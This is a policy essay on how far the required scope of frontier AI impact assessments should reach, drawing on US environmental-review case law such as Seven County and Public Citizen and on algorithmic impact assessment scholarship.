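# How far downstream a frontier AI impact assessment should be required to look

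## What an impact assessment is, and how a model's effects reach the world

An impact assessment is a study of a decision's likely effects, done before the decision is made. The modern form dates from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US law of 1970 that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a power plant, before taking them. American states and other countries copied it, and impact assessments now also cover privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing and data protection. Over the past decade, scholars and lawmakers have applied the idea to algorithms and, more recently, to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

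Any law that requires an impact assessment has to fix the assessment's scope, meaning the set of effects the assessor must study. This is hard for a power plant and harder for a general-purpose model. Many other people work with the model after its developer has finished with it, and the harms that worry people most tend to happen after several of them have made their own choices. How many of those choices should the developer have to trace? Environmental lawyers have argued over much the same question for fifty years, and their tests are the obvious place to look for an answer.

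### What the study is for

An impact assessment informs a decision but does not forbid one, even when it predicts serious harm. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a permit for a downhill ski resort in a national forest, the US Supreme Court said the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire local mule deer herd would be lost, provided it had first followed the required procedure. The Court repeated the point in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, calling the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, 2025). The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* that completing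 a review does not automatically grant or deny approval, though an agency may be unable to approve a project without one.

The case for impact assessments rests on the information they produce. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) says they should make the people who build something think about its effects while it is still easy to change, and leave a record of what those people decided and why, which outsiders and later lawmakers can use. Critics have called the NEPA process slow, costly and toothless.

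There is some sign that assessments achieve the first goal. Sponsors who want to avoid the delay of a full study often promise to reduce the damage at the design stage, so that the agency can find that no significant effect remains. Froomkin (2015) describes this practice in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, but adds that agencies follow up too little and that in many cases nobody knows whether the sponsor kept the promise.

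### The steps, and why scoping matters most

The process starts with screening, in which the agency decides whether a project needs a full study. Under NEPA, most do not. The agency checks whether the law covers the project, then whether a regulation already exempts that class of activity. If the law applies and no exemption does, the agency usually writes a short environmental assessment. This ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the full report that NEPA requires for actions with significant effects. Froomkin estimates that perhaps one in a hundred projects reaches a full EIS.

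The next step is scoping, in which the agency decides which effects, which alternatives, what area and what span of years the statement will cover. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) describes the federal regulations then in force, which let the public comment during scoping, before any draft existed, and again once the draft was released.

The assessors then estimate what will happen if the project goes ahead and compare that with what will happen if it does not, or if the agency picks an alternative. For a river, they compare the likely level of pollutants with and without the project. The 2017 regulations required agencies to treat doing nothing as one of the options.

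The agency then takes comments on the draft and has to reply to them. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) show in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* how this process has grown. In a 1977 statement for an oil reserve in a Texas salt dome, the comments and replies filled fifteen pages. For a project in 2020, the US Army Corps of Engineers received and answered about 59,000 comments. After replying, the agency makes its decision, and opponents can argue in court that the statement was inadequate.

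Scoping does more than any of the other steps to determine what an assessment can find. If the agency leaves an effect out, nobody collects data on it or compares the alternatives by it, and a member of the public who raises it in the comments will be told that it lies outside the study. The scope also determines which experts are needed. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a toxin in groundwater. Chemists can explain how it moves through the soil, clinicians how it affects the body, and developmental psychologists how children who have swallowed it learn at school. An assessment that stops at the water needs only the chemists. Each further link towards the harm needs another discipline and adds uncertainty, which is a good reason to limit how far an assessment looks.

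Stopping too early also has documented drawbacks. Before the Alaska oil pipeline was built, Inuit leaders feared for whole ways of life, partly because of the influx of construction workers. *Measuring Justice*, a set of field notes from the New York research institute Data & Society, reports that the environmental impact statement covered the pipeline's ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine those social effects, and that government officials then used it to justify construction.

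A more recent example is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 of its part in the conflict in Myanmar. The consultants worked through the rights in the international declarations, such as security, privacy and free expression, and found effects on several of them. Metcalf and colleagues complain that the flight of some 650,000 Rohingya refugees to Bangladesh, to which critics accused Facebook of contributing, is missing from the report. The consultants could leave this out without falsifying anything, because they had framed the inquiry around abstract rights rather than the people who had lost their homes.

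### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

Assessors sort effects by how they connect to the action. Suppose the Forest Service permits a ski resort like the one in *Methow Valley*, and the resort company fells trees to make the runs. Felling the trees is a direct effect because it happens at the same time and place as the action.

An indirect effect also comes from the action but occurs later or elsewhere. When the Forest Service permits a ski resort, for example, skiers arrive, other people build hotels and holiday houses for them down the valley, and the chimneys and cars pollute the winter air. The smoke is an effect of the permit in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the Forest Service did not authorise the chimneys.

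A cumulative effect is the combined effect of the action being assessed and other past, present and expected actions, whoever takes them. If ranches, a road and a housing estate have already taken most of a deer herd's winter land, a resort that takes only a little more may still wipe out the herd, even though each project looks harmless when studied alone.

All three categories rely on the idea of a but-for cause, which is something without which the effect would not have happened. The resort is a but-for cause of the hotels if nobody would have built them without it. Every assessor uses some version of this idea to predict how a world with the project would differ from a world without it. Metcalf and colleagues remark that this comparison makes assessment as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise, since nobody can observe the world without the project.

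However, the but-for question is a poor rule for setting scope, because it includes far too much and also excludes effects that plainly belong. Without the resort, a carpenter would not have moved to the valley and his daughter would not have been born there, so whatever she does at forty counts as an effect of the permit. The test excludes too much when, for example, two resorts open in the same winter and either one alone would have driven off the deer. The herd would still have left if only one of them had opened, so by the but-for test neither resort caused the loss, even though together they obviously did.

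### From the training run to everybody else

A frontier model starts to have effects before anyone outside the company can use it. Training occupies large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the data centres' use of power and water is a familiar kind of environmental effect. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model responds to what people type into it. The company's own staff typically use the model first, to write code or run experiments. Anything that goes wrong at this stage happens on the developer's premises and under its instructions.

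A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests, either through its own chatbot or through a programming interface to which other companies connect their software. Every request then passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can filter what comes in and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Or the developer can publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then download the model, alter it and run it where the developer cannot monitor it, and nobody can recall the published weights.

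After a developer releases a model, companies and people called deployers build products on it or put it to use. Many fine-tune it first, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does one job better or in a particular style. They connect it to databases and other software, and they may sell the result to customers who don't know whose model it runs on. Users then use the product in ways that neither the deployer nor the developer planned.

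A model's downstream effects are those that arise after its developer releases it, through deployers, users or others. Some reach beyond users to people who never used the model, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranked or a pensioner who received a message it wrote. The most distant are effects on society that no one person experiences as an event, such as a change in how many beginners an industry hires.

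A model's effects branch far more than a ski resort's. An assessor can walk around a single resort, but one model can be built into thousands of products at once, in hospitals, law firms and schools, each using it differently. The path can also loop back, because one model's output can be used to train another. Much of this path is hidden from the public. Writing about much simpler systems, Selbst pointed out in 2021 that the public could not see how particular design choices affected results downstream, or whether firms were measuring those results at all.

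### Five cases

Five cases cover most of the ways in which a downstream effect can connect to a developer. They run roughly from near to far.

In Case A, a user asks the developer's own chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The answer is wrong, and the user follows it and falls ill. The developer trained the model and runs the product, and the only other decision involved is the user's decision to trust the answer.

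In Case B, the hiring screen, an employer fine-tunes the model on its past hiring records and uses the new version to screen job applicants. The new version rejects qualified older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. Here a deployer has altered the model and chosen how to use it, and the people harmed never used it themselves.

Case C is a cyberattack. A criminal uses the model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and to write the program that exploits it. The criminal does this deliberately, although the developer's terms of use forbid it.

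Case D involves a copy of the model. Another firm sends the developer's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy gains much of the original's skill but none of its safeguards. Swindlers then use the copy to write fraudulent messages. They have no dealings with the original developer, whose own model wrote none of the messages.

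In Case E (the missing jobs), many firms adopt models from many developers over several years, and each firm hires somewhat fewer beginners than before. Entry-level hiring falls across the economy, though nobody has broken a rule and nobody could trace the decline to a particular model.

The but-for test already gives strange results here. It handles case A well unless the user would have found the same bad advice on a website. In case B, the answer depends on how the model compares with the human recruiters the employer would otherwise have used. They have biases too, and Selbst conceded in 2021 that nobody could yet predict in detail whether a given system would be more or less biased than people.

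In cases C and D, the result of the but-for test depends on what the criminal and the copying firm would have done without the model, which the developer is badly placed to know. In case E, the test fails as it does with the two resorts. If any one developer's model were unavailable, the firms would buy another, so no developer is a but-for cause of the fall in hiring, even though all of them together helped to bring it about. An assessor who relied on the but-for test alone would leave out the effect that touches the most people.

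### Studying an effect and paying for it

Requiring a developer to study an effect is different from blaming the developer for it. The law distinguishes the two, and any sensible discussion of scope must do the same, because people easily confuse them.

NEPA creates no criminal or civil penalties, as Froomkin notes. A plaintiff can complain in federal court that an EIS is incomplete, and if she wins, the court orders the agency to reconsider, which includes redoing the study. The delay can be long and expensive, but nobody receives compensation for environmental harm, such as harm to the valley's deer. In a liability case, by contrast, a particular person has already been harmed, and a court decides whether a particular defendant must pay for it.

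If a legislature sets the scope of study too wide, assessors waste time and may bury the important findings under hundreds of irrelevant pages. A court that sets liability too wide makes a company pay for what a stranger chose to do. A developer can therefore reasonably be required to study the hospital attack in case C while owing the hospital nothing. Conversely, under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the developer in case A might have to pay for a freak reaction that no assessor could have been expected to list.

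The two duties affect each other. A developer that wrote in March that its model could help people attack hospitals will have trouble arguing in November that nobody foresaw such an attack. Metcalf and colleagues note that assessments under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill put before the US Congress in 2019, would have been discoverable, meaning that the other side in a lawsuit could have obtained them. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a narrow or vague study. This makes it hard to get assessments that are both wide in scope and candid, and a legislature may have to limit how far plaintiffs can use them as evidence.

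### How the idea reached algorithms

Scholars brought environmental assessment to computing largely because they found legal liability inadequate. In 2015, Froomkin compared mass surveillance by cameras, phone tracking and other sensors to pollution, because whoever collects the data gains while the people observed are harmed without their consent, like the neighbours of a factory. Lawsuits offered these people little help. Established privacy claims mostly do not cover data collection in public places, and class actions fail because each victim has suffered a different harm that is hard to value in money.

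Froomkin proposed "Privacy Impact Notices" instead, which those running large public and private projects would have to publish before starting. Under his scheme, people could go to court to have a bad notice corrected, which they could not do with the privacy assessments federal agencies already wrote under a 2002 law. The notices would cover only consequences for personal privacy, not the broader effects of surveillance on society, which some European proposals included.

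Selbst's 2017 article followed the same reasoning but started from software that predicts where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved in it. Selbst imagined a police list of likely participants in shootings on which 95 per cent of the names belong to black men. Some of the imbalance might come from skewed arrest data, some from how the designers defined what to predict, and some from real differences in crime. It may be impossible to tell how much each contributes. If so, anti-discrimination law, which requires a decision-maker to be at fault, will hold no one responsible.

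Selbst proposed an "algorithmic impact statement", modelled closely on the EIS. Before buying such software, a police department would have to compare the alternatives, including not buying it, and measure how each would affect different groups. The assessment would have to come first because a department that has already paid for the software will rarely decide against it. Selbst wanted the requirement to produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist, not necessarily to curtail the technology.

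*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out a framework for public agencies. Canada's Treasury Board began to require federal agencies that automate decisions to complete a scored questionnaire, with items such as whether the stakes are very high. Mehta and colleagues looked at one completed Canadian form, for a tool that assesses employee reviews, and found little discussion of why the tool might produce bad effects. They suspect that the form may work mainly as a rubber stamp.

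By 2021 scholars had become more sceptical. Metcalf and colleagues argued that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm that the parties to an assessment agree to use because they can measure it. An environmental impact statement, for example, measures pollutants in the water but not the illness that follows. Metcalf and colleagues also warned that a company that judges its own assessment will end up defining what counts as adequate. Selbst expected firms to carry out the assessments themselves because only they have the necessary knowledge. He doubted that this would improve design at companies that merely wanted to comply, but he thought the record the assessments produced could be enough to make the effort worthwhile.

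Most of these proposals begin with a fairly definite system in a fairly definite place, such as a network of street cameras or one police department's software, so the assessor can find out who lives in the district. A frontier developer about to release a general-purpose model has no such district and usually no list of uses. The question of scope, which Froomkin could settle in a sentence or two, therefore has to be answered before anyone can start writing the assessment.

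## Proximate cause as a limit on what must be studied

American courts faced the problem of but-for causes in liability cases long before they reviewed environmental impact statements. In those cases they require a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the effect to justify legal responsibility. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg has to pay for the injury. If the pedestrian takes up day trading while she spends a month at home and loses her savings, the driver does not owe her for that loss, even though it would not have happened if he had braked. The US Supreme Court has used the same idea since 1983 to limit what agencies must study, and in 2025 it set a very narrow limit.

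### A reactor and some lorries

The Supreme Court first compared the causation required under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to proximate cause in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether the plant's owner could restart its undamaged reactor. Neighbours argued that a restart would harm their mental health and that the Commission had to study this. The Court accepted that the restart would be a but-for cause of the distress, but held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. It found that distress about the risk of another accident was too remote from any such change.

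*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned a federal safety agency's rules for Mexican lorry firms applying to operate in the United States. The President had decided to lift a long ban on those firms once the rules existed, so without the rules there would have been no lorries and no extra exhaust. The Supreme Court held that this but-for link did not make the agency responsible for the exhaust. It relied heavily on the fact that the agency had no power to keep the lorries out.

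Neither case was typical, because distress is an unusual effect for an environmental statement and the safety agency had no real choice. Far more often, the dispute is about physical pollution from something that other people will build or expand because the project exists. The Court resolved a dispute of that kind in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025) writing for the majority.

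### The railway in Utah

In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The basin holds large reserves of waxy crude, an oil so thick that producers move it in heated tanker lorries over narrow mountain roads. The railway would carry it towards refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The counties acknowledged that moving oil would be the line's main purpose.

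The Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published its final EIS in August 2021. Kavanaugh put its length at more than 3,600 pages, while the three justices who wrote separately counted a 600-page report and said the rest was appendices and replies to comments. The EIS covered wetlands, land use, recreation, air pollution around the works and the movements of big game.

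The Surface Transportation Board also considered some of the railway's downstream effects. It forecast how many wells the railway might add to the basin and estimated that the extra oil could lead to greenhouse gas emissions equal to 0.04 to 0.1 per cent of the world's total. Sweden and Ireland each emit about 0.1 per cent. But the Board did not fully analyse how more drilling would affect the basin or how more refining would affect the Gulf Coast. It reasoned that other agencies would have to approve any new wells, that nobody knew which refineries would take the oil, and that it regulated neither the wells nor the refineries. In December 2021 it approved the line, having concluded that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

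Eagle County, Colorado, where the oil trains would run on existing track beside the Colorado River, challenged the approval, as did several environmental groups. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the drilling and refining were both reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have studied them more closely, for instance by estimating the refineries' emissions in the regions likely to receive the oil. The court cancelled both the statement and the approval.

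The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 29 May 2025. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, though three relied only on the Board's lack of power to refuse a railway because of its cargo. The five in the majority held that judges should have deferred to the Board about how far to look, and that in any case NEPA did not require the Board to study the wells and refineries.

### The majority's argument

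The argument for leaving out the wells and refineries has four premises:

1. NEPA requires an agency to study the effects of the "proposed action", which here meant 88 miles of track.
2. An agency is not responsible for an effect merely because the effect would not happen without the action, or because somebody could foresee it.
3. When an effect comes from a separate project, that project breaks the chain of proximate cause.
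4. The agency may draw any reasonable and "manageable line" between the effects it studies and the rest, and courts should accept it.

Kavanaugh's point about the proposed action is correct, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. The phrase identifies the action whose effects the agency must study, but leaves open how far those effects travel. Kavanaugh accepts that an agency may have to consider run-off that harms fish many miles downstream, or fumes that drift into another region. The 1970 text also required agencies to report on the long-term productivity of the environment and on any irreversible use of resources, which suggests that Congress was interested in more than the land under the rails.

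Whether a deployer's product looks remote under an AI law depends a lot on how the legislature names the action to be assessed. The product looks remote if the action is "training a model", but not if it is "offering a model for others to build on", because deployers' products are the purpose of that action.

The claim about responsibility is partly right, because some limit beyond but-for causation and bare foreseeability is plainly necessary. Kavanaugh lists chains that an assessor could follow indefinitely: an airport may lead to a stretch of motorway, a pipeline to a power plant, a housing estate to an underground station. But the argument uses "responsible" to mean both "to blame for the effect" and "obliged to find out about it", without distinguishing them. The dispute was about whether the Board would decide better if it knew more about the refineries, which did not require blaming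 the Board for a refinery in Louisiana.

Kavanaugh replies that a foreseeable effect may still be irrelevant to the agency's decision. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's decision to approve the railway for its economic benefits. A railway built mainly to carry oil produces most of its benefits by carrying oil, so the Board counted the gains from the oil trade and set aside much of its harm. A frontier developer would make the same mistake if it counted its customers' higher output as a benefit of a release but treated its customers' misuse as someone else's project.

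### What makes a project separate?

The limit depends mostly on the word "separate". Kavanaugh gives several reasons for applying it to the wells and refineries: they lie elsewhere or in the future, third parties would start them, and other agencies regulate them. Distance and delay alone can't make an effect separate, because the run-off counts as an effect of the project. Nor is a third party's decision enough by itself, at least if proximate cause means what it means in liability cases, where someone else's later choice only sometimes breaks the chain of causation. The point about other regulators concerns an agency's power over an effect, which it could lack even if the effect were very close to its project.

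The only remaining basis for excluding the effects is the Board's own description of the railway and the oil fields as "separate, independent projects", which the majority endorsed. This reasoning is nearly circular. The effects fall outside the study because they belong to separate projects, and the projects are separate because the agency has not treated them as part of the action.

The majority has a point. Producers were already getting oil out by lorry, so drilling did not depend entirely on the railway, and the law would require the railway to carry any other freight that customers brought to it. In that sense the railway and the drilling could each exist without the other. But independence is a matter of degree, and the Board had forecast extra wells because it expected the line to increase drilling.

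Kavanaugh acknowledges that some cases are unclear. His example, which is close to *Methow Valley*, is housing built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort. He would ask whether the two form a single project within the agency's authority, and would let the agency decide. The case for studying hotels and holiday houses that other people build further down the valley a few years later would be much weaker. After this decision, the Forest Service could probably leave out both those buildings and the smoke from their chimneys, even if everyone involved expected them.

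The "manageable line" is easier to defend, at least for a federal agency. An agency usually knows better than a judge which facts bear on its decision, and somebody has to choose a stopping point. The argument is weaker for a frontier developer, which knows more about its model than any court does but also benefits financially from a short list of effects. If courts defer to anyone about where an AI assessment stops, a regulator is a better candidate than the company that wants to release the model.

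The decision binds lower courts, which may no longer order an agency to study a separate project just because that project is foreseeable or would not exist without the one under review. It has also affected agencies directly. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses gas pipelines, changed one of its environmental analysis requirements, citing the ruling and earlier regulatory changes. A case argued in October 2026 concerns a different question, whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires a review at all.

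### A limit made for damages

Proximate cause was invented to limit damages. A moment's carelessness can start a chain of losses with no natural end, and it seems unfair to ruin one person by making them pay for every loss. That reason for the limit doesn't apply to a duty to study and inform, which doesn't expose anyone to such damages.

In a footnote to *Metropolitan Edison* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that a causal link too weak to justify damages might still be strong enough to belong in an environmental impact statement (EIS), and that the reverse could also be true. Courts had to look at the purposes of each law. The phrase "manageable line" comes from the same footnote, but Kavanaugh quotes it several times without that caution.

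NEPA's purpose is to inform a decision, so the natural limit would be to weigh how much a piece of information would help the decision against the effort needed to get it. Kavanaugh endorses something like this when he invokes a "rule of reason" based on how useful new information would be. This test is better than proximate cause, and it can lead to a different result. The Board's emissions estimate took up a small part of a very long study, and it showed that an 88-mile railway might lead to emissions on the scale of a small country's.

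The majority's best reply concerns delay and cost. Opponents of a project search the EIS for gaps and sue. Agencies that fear losing then study more remote effects, so the next EIS is longer and takes more time. Some builders give up or never start, and those who finish pay more. Kavanaugh notes that opponents have also used NEPA against wind and solar farms, and he includes data centres among the projects that have become fewer and more expensive. The Utah railway was approved in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Court ruled three and a half years later.

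The figures support at least part of this. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) cites a White House economic analysis that found an EIS took about 4.2 years on average as of 2022. Unsuccessful lawsuits added a median of 18 months, and successful ones about two and a half years. Major statements ran to about 1,700 pages with appendices, compared with about 400 in the 1970s. These figures don't measure how much of the time was spent on distant effects. As Waters points out, page counts also don't show how much of a statement is padding and how much is findings.

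A legislature can also save time without excluding any class of effect. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. More importantly, much of the delay the majority describes resulted from what happened after a court found a gap. A wide scope is much riskier for everybody who wants a railway if one missing chapter can stop the project than if the agency only has to write the chapter while construction continues. A legislature that dislikes delay can therefore soften the penalty for an inadequate study and leave the scope wide.

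### Permission to stop and orders to stop

*Seven County* lets an agency limit its review to its own project but does not forbid it to go further. Kavanaugh says the Board deserved no "bonus points" for studying more than NEPA demanded, but he finds nothing unlawful in its forecasts of wells and emissions. He also accepts that good practice may call for more than a court can order.

The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, went further. Under its scope clause, agencies "may not consider" effects outside the limit. If that had been the law in 2021, the Board would probably have had to remove its estimate of emissions from other people's use of the oil. The project's sponsor could also have challenged the study in court for covering too much.

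The rationale for a prohibition is that permission to write shorter statements may not be enough. If the majority is right that agencies write long statements because they fear being sued, they will study distant effects anyway. A prohibition removes that incentive, but it also requires agencies to ignore things they already know, including things that might have changed their decisions, and to decide that an effect is too remote before they have looked at it.

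The prohibition would be perverse in an AI law. A developer might test its model before release and find that it can break into a hospital's network without much help. If the law treated later attacks as other people's projects and forbade studying them, the developer would have to omit what is perhaps its most important finding from the assessment. A law that made studying later attacks optional would at least allow the developer to report the finding.

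### The permitting Act of December 2026

Congress has since changed NEPA. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, and calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

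The clearest changes concern lawsuits. Opponents used to have up to six years to challenge a review and now have 150 days. Only people who commented during the public comment period can sue, unless that period came before the Act, according to ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, a guide from members of two Senate committees. A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction. In the Senate's November version, the project's approval remains in force while the agency corrects the review. So a plaintiff who shows that an EIS is incomplete can still get it improved, but can no longer halt the project on that ground.

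The Act's effect on the scope of what must be studied is less clear. The November draft, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), opens by describing NEPA as a procedure for considering "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" and informing the public about them. The appeals court that was reversed in *Seven County* used the same language, though a statement of purpose need not override a more specific rule. The same sentence of the draft limits the procedure to the human environment "of the United States", which would exclude harm abroad. An AI law with that wording could exclude a disaster like the one in Myanmar, however close the causal link was.

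Waters, writing two days before the signing, gives a much narrower account, in which the bill directs agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project, and to leave out speculative effects, effects separate in time or place, and effects of other projects. Waters relies on a legislative analysis and quotes no clause. Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarises the bill as introduced in September and mentions no such limit in describing its provisions on purposes, definitions and levels of review.

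In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter to senators from scholars of environmental law, Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) list the twelve provisions of the bill they consider most harmful. Their objections include the loss of remedies and the freezing of scientific evidence. None of the twelve headings concerns indirect effects, although critics might have been expected to object to a limit of this kind. This is only weak evidence that they had no objection to it, since a broad heading can cover a narrow clause.

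It is unclear whether Congress has written proximate cause into NEPA. If it has, and if agencies may consider "only" the closer effects, they can no longer study the more remote effects that *Seven County* allowed them to consider. If it has not, *Seven County* still limits what agencies must study, but they may look further when they think the information useful. Agencies will have to choose a reading soon, since they have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

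One limit in the November draft depends on dates rather than causes. *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo against the bill, quotes a clause under which no agency "shall be required to consider" research that appears after it has announced a study, though it may still do so. Bookbinder objects that an environmental impact statement can take years, so an agency could lawfully ignore years of science. The same rule would do more damage in AI, where a few months of testing can change what people know about a model.

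The Act also weakens the majority's best reason for a narrow scope, which is delay. Plaintiffs now have a short deadline to sue and cannot stop construction, so they can cause far less delay than before. But agencies also have less reason to be thorough. Bookbinder predicts that one could write a two-page EIS finding no significant harm from a coal-fired power plant and probably never be sued. Bookbinder opposes the bill and has reason to choose an extreme example, but the incentive to do less is real, and a broad duty to study may produce very little study if nobody can enforce it.

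### Is a fine-tuned product a separate project?

If a legislature applied the majority's approach to frontier models, developers would argue that whatever a deployer builds is a separate project. The hiring screen in case B resembles a refinery in Louisiana in that the employer makes it later, in another place, for its own reasons and with its own data, and the developer may never hear of it.

Unlike a refinery, which contains no part of the railway, the hiring screen is largely the developer's model. Fine-tuning typically adjusts a model that has already learned most of what it will know, so a tendency to mark down older applicants could easily survive the adjustment. A defect passed from the developer's model into the employer's product looks more like the run-off that Kavanaugh accepts as an effect of the project itself, although the harm occurs further downstream.

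This suggests that the answer depends on where the bias came from. If the original model already favoured younger applicants, the bias is an effect of the developer's model and belongs in the developer's assessment. If the model learned the bias from the employer's old hiring records, the developer can call it an effect of a separate project. The distinction is sensible but very awkward to apply, because nobody can tell where the bias came from without testing the model before and after fine-tuning. The assessor would have to do much of the study to learn whether it was required. The sources may also be mixed, as Selbst found with the imagined police list, in which case a single measure of bias would combine effects that belong in the developer's assessment with effects the developer can attribute to a separate project.

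Whether the employer's use counts as a separate project also depends on how the developer releases the model. NEPA covered both construction and operation, so the Board had to study the trains on the new line as well as the laying of the track. If the employer's version runs on the developer's servers, every CV passes through a service that the developer operates, and it is hard to call that service somebody else's project. If the employer downloads the weights and runs them itself, "separate" fits better. A developer could therefore shrink its assessment by publishing its weights, even though it would then have less chance of noticing or correcting the harm.

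### The five cases under the majority's rule

Even on this narrow approach, the assessment would still cover the wrong medical answer in case A, because a person does not start a project of her own by reading and believing the chatbot's answer. In case B, the developer would have to study the biases its model brings to the hiring screen but could leave out the employer's contribution.

The hospital attack in case C has all the features of a separate project. A criminal plans it for their own ends, and the developer does not know when or where it will happen. The developer can foresee such attacks well enough to forbid them in its terms of use, but under *Seven County* foreseeing them does not create a duty to study them. A developer could therefore end its assessment at the point where the model produces the program, which would exclude one of the harms that people most want a frontier assessment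 to cover.

Proximate cause divides Case D oddly. The copying firm queries the developer's own service, so the copying is part of what the developer operates, like the trains on the line. The copy itself is another firm's model, and a third group commits the fraud. The developer would have to report how easily others can copy its model, but would not have to study what they might do with a copy that has no safeguards.

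In case E, the rule leaves the developer with nothing to study. Each firm that hires fewer beginners makes its own decision, often using another company's model, and the developer can call each of those decisions separate. The developer may still count the hours of work its model saves as a benefit, just as the Board counted the benefits of the oil trade.

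## Power to prevent: tying the duty to what the assessor controls

Three of the eight justices in *Seven County* did not need to decide whether the refineries were a separate project, because the Surface Transportation Board had no power to refuse the railway over its cargo. The rationale for this limit is that an assessment exists to inform a decision, and knowing about an effect will not change the decision if the decision-maker can do nothing about it. This is a different and better rationale than proximate cause, under which courts often place the limit.

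This limit is hard to apply to AI because a developer largely chooses how much power over its model to keep, whereas federal agencies get their powers from Congress.

### An agency that could not refuse

The limit comes from *Public Citizen*, the 2004 case about Mexican lorries. In 1982 Congress stopped new permits for Mexican firms and let the President decide when to resume them. In 2001, after an international panel found that the ban broke a trade agreement, the President said he would lift it once new safety rules were ready. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing the firms' applications until it issued those rules.

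The agency therefore controlled the timing, but little else. A separate law required it to register any firm "willing and able to comply" with its safety and financial requirements, and it had no power to regulate exhaust. After the ban ended, it could not legally have rejected a qualified firm for running dirty lorries. Its environmental study covered the fumes and noise from extra roadside inspections but not the pollution from the lorries' journeys.

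The Supreme Court unanimously accepted that study. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, held that an agency is not a legally relevant cause of an effect that it has "no ability to prevent" because its statutory authority is limited. *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll*, a FindLaw commentary, objects that the rules were closely connected to the pollution. Thomas's conclusion does not depend on denying that connection, because the agency would have had to let the lorries in however much it found they polluted.

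A stronger objection, which the California Attorney General made in a brief, is that the agency's approach would deprive states, local governments and the public of information they needed to reduce the harm. Thomas answered in a footnote that NEPA's main purpose is to improve the agency's own decisions. That reading of NEPA is defensible, but a legislature writing an AI law is free to give assessments a broader purpose.

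### A duty that grows with authority

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with Kavanaugh about the result in *Seven County* but not the reasons. She turned the *Public Citizen* rule into a sliding scale, in which an agency's duty to study environmental effects increases with its authority to consider and prevent them.

Under Sotomayor's approach, a court would start with the agency's statute. If the statute does not allow the agency to modify or reject a project because of some effect, the agency may ignore that effect. If the statute does allow it, the agency may still leave out effects too remote from its task, and a court should intervene only if that choice was arbitrary. She explains the Three Mile Island case this way, since preventing nuclear accidents, unlike preventing anxiety, is central to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's job.

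The statute limited the Board's power over the Utah railway. Railways are common carriers, which must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so the Board could not approve the line on condition that it carried no oil. The law also favours approving new railways, and none of the fifteen policies that the Board had to consider concerns what customers do with the cargo. One member, Oberman, disagreed, arguing that the Board could refuse a line whose "entire purpose" was to stimulate oil production. His colleagues took a narrower view of the Board's powers, which also reduced the range of effects they had to study.

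The contrasting case is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017), usually called *Sabal Trail* after the largest of the three gas pipelines involved. Two Florida utilities had committed to buying almost all the gas the pipelines could carry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the project without estimating the greenhouse gases from burning that gas. But Congress had told FERC to consider "the public convenience and necessity", and FERC could refuse a pipeline that would do too much environmental harm. The court therefore ordered FERC to estimate emissions from the power plants that would burn the gas or explain more specifically why it couldn't.

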